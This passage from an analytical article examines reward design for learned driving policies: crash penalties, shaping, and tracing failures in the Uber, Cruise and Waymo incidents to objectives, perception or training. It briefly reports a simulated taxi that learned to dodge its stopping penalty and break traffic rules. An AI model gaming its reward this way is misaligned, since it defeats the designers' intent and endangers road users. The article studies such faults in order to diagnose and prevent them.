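| Cornelisse and colleagues | 1 per trip of up to 9 seconds | −0.75 | 57% of trips |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* | 25 per trip | −15 (pedestrian) | 62.5% of trips |
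| *Beyond Policy Support* | at most 27.5 per 3.2 seconds | −5, and nothing for that stretch | 85% of stretches |
| Sisask and colleagues | 0.25 per waypoint | at most −2.4 at 50 km/h | one crash per 10 waypoints |

Little has changed by this measure since the survey. Under each of these rewards, setting out would score higher than staying parked, even at crash rates that no road authority would tolerate.

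Other factors besides the reward also shape these policies. *Beyond Policy Support* uses separate penalties to keep the policy close to situations found in recorded driving. Safe reinforcement learning usually limits risk through a constraint outside the reward. Sisask and colleagues deliberately made some of their simulated drivers careless. Cornelisse and colleagues were training simulated road users to test other systems, not to drive real cars.

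The trained policies also crashed far less often than they could have while still scoring better than parking. In new scenes, about 0.44% of the road users trained by Cornelisse and colleagues collided, compared with a break-even rate of 57%. A 9-second scene at 50 km/h covers 125 m, so this is roughly one crash every 28 km, and human drivers crash far less often. Jaeger and colleagues' car hit fewer pedestrians and vehicles than any other learned planner in their CARLA test, although its reward fails the preference check. It had 30 times as much training as earlier planners, which probably explains part of the lead. The reward also discourages crashes once a car can usually finish its route, because the alternative to crashing halfway is then arriving with 100 points rather than parking with 0.

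The flaw matters most when the car should not set out at all. If fog raised the van's chance of a crash to one in five, setting out would average 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 49, or about 90 points, under Jaeger and colleagues' reward, while waiting for the fog to lift would score zero. Designers who use such a reward need another rule to keep the car off the road in such conditions.

The work by Cornelisse and colleagues also shows why the last check covers what ends a trip. The table assumes that a crash ends it. In their simulator the car carries on after a crash, and if it then reaches its goal it scores 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. That is more than a parked car gets, so the same three weights fail the preference check in the simulator, though they pass it when a crash ends the trip.

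Shaping is still in use despite the survey's criticism. According to Jaeger and colleagues, the design by Toromanoff and colleagues became the dominant one for learned driving in CARLA, although it scored a crash at 599 and parking at 25. The Roach reward, which Jaeger and colleagues replaced, is of this type. Hand-written rules set its targets. This makes learning easier, but the car's driving then depends on the quality of those rules. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trains two networks of the same design to show what extra reward terms do. One has a reward that covers little more than goals and collisions, and the other has nearly all of Gigaflow's terms. Automation hasn't changed what rewards contain very much. For *Gran Turismo*, language models wrote rewards with the same categories as the hand-written one: progress, collisions, leaving the track and overtaking.

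### When a realistic penalty teaches the car not to move

People usually defend small penalties by arguing that a large one would teach a van early in training to stay parked, as described in the second section. At the start of training, the van might crash every 2 km, so with a penalty of 800,000 points per crash it would lose about 400,000 points per kilometre on average.

Knox and colleagues reply that a penalty suited to a beginner becomes too small as the driving improves, and that the objective describes the task, which doesn't change with the learner's skill. They propose fixing the true penalty in advance and treating any lower figure as temporary shaping. At 1 point per kilometre, the van gains points overall by driving as long as the crash penalty is smaller than the number of kilometres between crashes. The designers could therefore start with a penalty of 1, raise it to 50 when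 the van manages 100 km between crashes, and keep raising it until it reaches its true value of 800,000. The shaping is then gone and can't distort the final ranking of policies.

*Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* does something similar, with weights for collisions and progress that change as training advances.

The late stages need an enormous amount of driving. A van that crashes once in 800,000 km would produce about 2,000 crashes to train on in the 1.6 billion km of Gigaflow's training, but only about one in a million kilometres. Until there are enough crashes, each one will change the average return a lot.

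Designers can also start from a policy that already drives, usually one trained by imitation. Jaeger and colleagues describe an earlier project whose reward penalised collisions and leaving the road but did not reward progress. In traffic that reacts to the car, staying still would have been the best policy. The car still drove, partly because it had learned to by imitation and partly because the simulated traffic replayed recordings and would have hit a stationary car. Imitation can apparently get a car moving under an objective that favours parking, but later training may undo what the car learned.

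Knox and colleagues proposed these remedies but left it to future work to show that a car can learn from a reward that passes the first three checks. None of the newer rewards in the table would pass all three.

### Changing the reward after watching the car

All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues about their methods had worked by trial and error. They trained a car, disliked something about its driving, changed a weight and trained again. The final formula therefore depends on the learning algorithm and on how long each trial ran. A reward can also depend closely on other training settings. Roach's reward, for example, stopped working when researchers changed only the batch size. Tuning also biases comparisons between algorithms in favour of the one that the researchers used for it.

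Knox and colleagues accept two reasons for changing a reward after watching the car drive. Designers may adjust shaping that they have kept separate from the objective, because shaping is part of the teaching method. They may also change the objective if they see from the car's driving that the objective doesn't measure what they want.

*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) reports both acceptable and doubtful changes. Its simulated taxi has separate rewards for passenger requests to drive fast, drive comfortably or stop. At first the reward penalised the taxi if it failed to brake within a set distance of a red light or an occupied crossing, and the taxi learned to stop too early. When the researchers shortened the distance, the taxi found ways to avoid the penalty altogether and broke the rules.

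They then replaced the distances with an imaginary vehicle of zero length, which appears at the stop line whenever the light is yellow or red or a pedestrian is crossing. The taxi already had rewards for following other vehicles safely, so it now slowed for the line as it would for a car. This change is easy to defend because the researchers had seen that the old penalty didn't measure whether the taxi stopped where it should.

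The sizes of the rewards are harder to defend. Braoui and colleagues chose them by "empirical fine-tuning" to find the best balance between safety and efficiency: 2 points for a correct stop, −10 for a violation or a needless stop, and −50 for a collision. The taxi makes a decision every second and, in fast mode, earns up to 3 points per decision for its speed. A collision therefore cancels the reward from about 17 seconds of driving at the speed limit. If a needless stop loses 10 points at every step, as the formula implies, a taxi that stands still needlessly for six seconds loses 60 points, more than the 50 it would lose by crashing at once. Running the preference check would have revealed this problem before any training.

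The taxi had no collisions in 25 test runs. Its average speeds and times imply a road about 1.5 km long, so the runs total about 38 km. A taxi that crashed on one trip in nine would still have about a 5% chance of completing 25 runs without a collision.

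## Tracing bad driving back to its cause

A car may still drive badly even if its objective passes every check in the previous section. Suppose the van drives straight over a pedestrian crossing while a woman waits at the kerb, although the law requires it to give way. Raising the penalty for failing to give way helps only if the penalty was too low, and there are three other possible causes.

| Cause | What went wrong at the crossing | Remedy |
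|---|---|---|
| Faulty objective | driving through scored higher than giving way | change the formula |
| Failed training | giving way scored higher, but the network never learned to do it | train longer or differently |
| Mistaken perception | the software took the woman for a signpost | improve detection, tracking or prediction |
| Missing conditions | training included hardly any crossings with people waiting | add such scenes |

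A wrong diagnosis can make the driving worse. If the software also mistakes signposts for people, a higher penalty will make the van stop at empty crossings.

The loophole check also starts from a trained car's bad habits, but Knox and colleagues found no definite procedure for judging an objective this way.

### Scoring the drive and a corrected version

The main test compares the recorded drive with a corrected version that makes the smallest change needed to remove the bad behaviour. If the recorded drive scores higher under the objective, the objective is at fault, and better training would only make the car repeat the behaviour more reliably.

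The van's recorded trip took 20 minutes. The corrected version is identical except that the van stops at the crossing for 12 seconds. Suppose driving through carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the woman, and a trip with a crash scores −1,000, as in the first section. The table gives average scores under two definitions of a breach.

| What counts as a breach | Drive through | Give way |
|---|---|---|
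| failing to stop for anyone waiting or crossing | 23.9 | 29.8 |
| failing to stop for anyone already on the road | 29.9 | 29.8 |

Giving way scores much higher than driving through if the definition of a breach covers waiting pedestrians. Otherwise, driving through scores higher, because the 12 seconds saved are worth 0.2 points and the risk of a crash subtracts only 0.1. The designers can correct the definition, but the crash penalty is also too small. Without the penalty for a breach, a car with this objective would take a 1 in 5,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian to save 12 seconds.

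The scores have to include what might have happened. The van hit nobody, so a score based only on the recorded events would leave out the danger. The corrected drive must also be one the van could have chosen with the information available at the time. If a child runs out from behind a lorry, a drive in which the van brakes before she appears will always score higher, but that doesn't show the van made a mistake.

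If the corrected drive scores higher, the designers can score both drives again using the van's own record of the scene. If the software logged a signpost, stopping gains nothing and loses 0.2 points, so driving through scores higher. Since the objective ranked the drives correctly for the real street, this wrong ranking suggests that the error came from perception.

If giving way scores higher both times, the van had an accurate record and a sound objective but still chose badly. The designers can then count how many crossings in the training data had waiting pedestrians. If there were only a few, they should add more and retrain. If there were thousands, training failed to optimise the objective.

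Uber, Cruise and Waymo have not published the scores behind the incidents below, so an outsider can apply the test only roughly, by inferring from official reports which drive scored better under the design.

### Uber's delayed braking in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crossing. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash.

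The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed. It therefore kept predicting that she would stand still or move along the next lane. The software's designers had also not accounted for people who cross the road outside a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and operators had occasionally encountered such pedestrians.

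The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking because it was concerned that false alarms would make its cars brake or swerve violently. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then hard braking could not prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently.

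In the corrected drive, the car brakes as soon as the software recognises the emergency. The table shows the effect, estimated from the recorded speeds on the assumption that the brakes respond instantly.

| Response 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| As designed | 63 km/h |
| Braking at up to 7 m/s², with Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up | about 50 km/h |
| The same, with the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash | about 35 km/h |

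An objective that counted harm to people would score either kind of braking above what the car did. Uber's rules ranked both below it, which reveals a misjudged trade-off. The NTSB accepted that a short pause may be technically reasonable in an experimental system prone to false alarms. But the pause relied on an operator who was streaming a television show on her phone, and the car did not alert her when the pause began. The rule against braking unless it would prevent the crash is harder to defend, because it treated a collision at 35 km/h as no better than one at 63 km/h.

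Uber later removed both rules and reported no increase in false alarms. By then it had lowered its maximum testing speed from 72 km/h to 40, so this doesn't show that the pause was unnecessary at the higher speed.

The perception fault probably mattered more. In Uber's own simulation, newer software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the impact and braked in time to avoid her.

### Cruise's pull-over in San Francisco

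On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her at 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her 6 m.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from two investigations that Cruise had commissioned. The software had wrongly identified a side impact and did not detect anyone under the car. Cruise had designed the taxi to pull over after some collisions to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, which despite its name only means a stable stop. A mapping error also contributed. The car stopped again only because the trapped woman made a wheel slip. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 30 m.

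In the corrected drive, the taxi stays where it is. Any objective that counts injuries would rank this above pulling over in the real scene, where someone was under the car. This points to a perception fault, since the software recorded nobody under the car, and pulling over would then rank higher because it clears the lane.

But the rule also let the car move before anyone could check. Remote staff were connected within five seconds and had seen the pedestrian on the bonnet, but by then the taxi was already moving. On the van's scale, waiting ten seconds loses 0.17 points and a death loses 26 million. The wait is therefore worthwhile if it prevents a death in one of about 150 million such stops, ignoring the danger of leaving the car stationary in a traffic lane. Koopman argues that the car should have needed approval from remote staff before it moved.

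An earlier moment in the same incident may be better evidence about the objective. While the woman was on the crossing in the taxi's own lane, the taxi sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h because a learned model correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman notes that Californian law still requires drivers to slow down or otherwise take care when they approach someone on a crossing. Since perception and prediction were working, the most likely explanation is that the design gave this duty little or no weight, but confirming this would require seeing Cruise's cost function.

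### Waymo and stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such buses but drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars have features that prevent them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that release, the software sometimes treated a stopped car as blocking the bus and moved it on.

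In the corrected drive, the car waits until the bus withdraws its stop arm. The old software ranked getting out of the way above waiting, and Waymo's remedy reverses that order. Of these cases, this is the clearest example of a misjudged trade-off. The features were older than the August release, so the wrong order was already in the software but didn't cause this behaviour until the prediction method changed. Repairing only the predictions would have hidden the wrong order again. Waymo recalled 3,067 cars and knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

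The violations continued after Waymo had updated every car. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. The Waymo car stopped and sent a remote worker a query about whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove on while the stop arms were still out. Given that answer, even a sound objective would favour driving on. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so a network trained to imitate the traffic on that street would have learned to do the same.

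In November 2026 the regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had installed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. The remaining violations may come from more wrong answers by remote staff, an incomplete remedy or an unidentified cause.

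NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in January 2026. The child reported minor injuries, and the NTSB (2026) had not determined the cause. The corrected drive would probably pass the school more slowly, but Waymo has not made public whether its objective would score that drive higher.

The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reported that California barred Waymo from its freeways in November after several cars entered active roadworks. The software may have missed the closures, or detected them and given them too little weight. Waymo also recalled its software after a collision in which a car had followed a traffic officer's directions and the officer had been briefly hidden from view. That looks like a tracking fault similar to Uber's, though Waymo's short description doesn't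 prove it.

### Cars that stall or circle

Robotaxis have also stopped for harmless objects and repeatedly circled car parks. Suppose the van stops for a plastic bag. In the corrected drive it carries on, which saves time and hurts nobody. If the objective deducts 1,000 points for touching any object, stopping scores higher even in the real scene, so the objective is at fault.

With a better formula, the cause of the bad driving may be perception. Suppose the software estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that the bag is a child, and that driving on would kill a child one time in ten. At 26 million points for a death, driving on loses 2,600 points on average, the same as 43 hours of delay. The van is right to stop given that estimate, but the estimate needs correcting. If the chance were 1 in 10 million, the loss would equal only 16 seconds of delay. Uber's engineers faced the same uncertainty about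 false alarms and chose to risk the opposite error, failing to brake for a real hazard.

A passenger's video of a car circling a car park would not show which fault caused it. In the corrected drive, the car leaves by the exit. Because each lap takes time, leaving scores higher under almost any objective that penalises delay, unless reward shaping favours the laps. The cause is more likely to be a map that wrongly marks the exit as closed, or a planner that keeps rejecting the exit because of something beside it.

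### What the cases show about learned objectives

Engineers wrote Uber's pause and Cruise's pull-over as rules, and Waymo hasn't disclosed how much of its priority for buses is hand-written. No official account describes a network that learned to exploit a loophole in its reward, so these cases are poor evidence of how training affects an objective.

They are better evidence about which trade-offs are hard to set, because a reward has to set the same ones. Suppose a needless emergency stop loses 1 point, hitting a pedestrian loses 50, and only one alarm in 100 is real. Braking at every alarm loses an average of 0.99 points per alarm, while ignoring them all loses 0.5. A network trained on that reward would learn to ignore every alarm, which is worse than Uber's pause, even though nobody had written such a rule.

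A learned fault may also be harder to remove. Waymo's engineers found the faulty priority in October 2025 and had updated the whole fleet by 17 November. With a learned policy, they might have had to change the reward, retrain the network and check that the fault was gone. The rolling-stop recall suggests that a habit copied from human drivers can remain after the rules change.

### What an outsider would need

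| Case | Best reading of the public evidence | Record that would settle the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | perception fault, then a misjudged trade-off | little, since the NTSB published a detailed timeline |
| Cruise, dragging | perception fault, then a misjudged trade-off | scores for staying and for pulling over |
| Cruise, speeding up at the crossing | probably too little weight on a legal duty | the cost function |
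| Waymo, buses before the remedy | wrong priority, exposed by new predictions | scores for waiting and for moving |
| Waymo, buses after the remedy | unsettled, with one wrong remote answer | the reason for each decision to drive on |
| Waymo, closed lanes | unsettled | whether the software had detected the closure |
| Waymo, child near a school | unsettled | speed, line of sight and the score for a slower pass |
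| Stalling and circling | unsettled | the perception record and the score for each lap |

Regulators already ask for much of the perception record. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to supply video of each school-bus incident, with the car's planned paths and its predictions of where others would go. The agency also asked for an explanation of each decision, the role of remote staff and every relevant design change since March 2020. An investigator can often tell from those records whether perception failed. None of the 12 requests mentions a cost or reward function, although one covers any other planning elements that influenced a decision, which could include scores.

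Raw records aren't enough if nobody points out what they contain. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel into how the company had informed officials about the dragging. More than 100 employees knew of it before Cruise met officials the next day. Cruise planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", but in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later. The law firm worked for Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and did not interview the regulators.

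To run the corrected-trajectory test, an outsider would also need the objective and all its weights, the version in use at the time, and the alternatives the planner considered, with their scores. A network that turns sensor readings directly into driving commands may not score alternatives while it drives. The company would then have to provide its training reward, the weight it gave imitation, and a count of similar scenes in the training data.

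Companies are likely to treat their weights as trade secrets. A regulator could instead send the company two trajectories and ask which one scores higher. The answer is enough for the test and reveals much less than the scores would, since a few well-chosen score differences can reveal every weight if the formula is a simple weighted sum. To stop a company from changing the formula after a crash, the regulator could require it to deposit a sealed copy with each software release.
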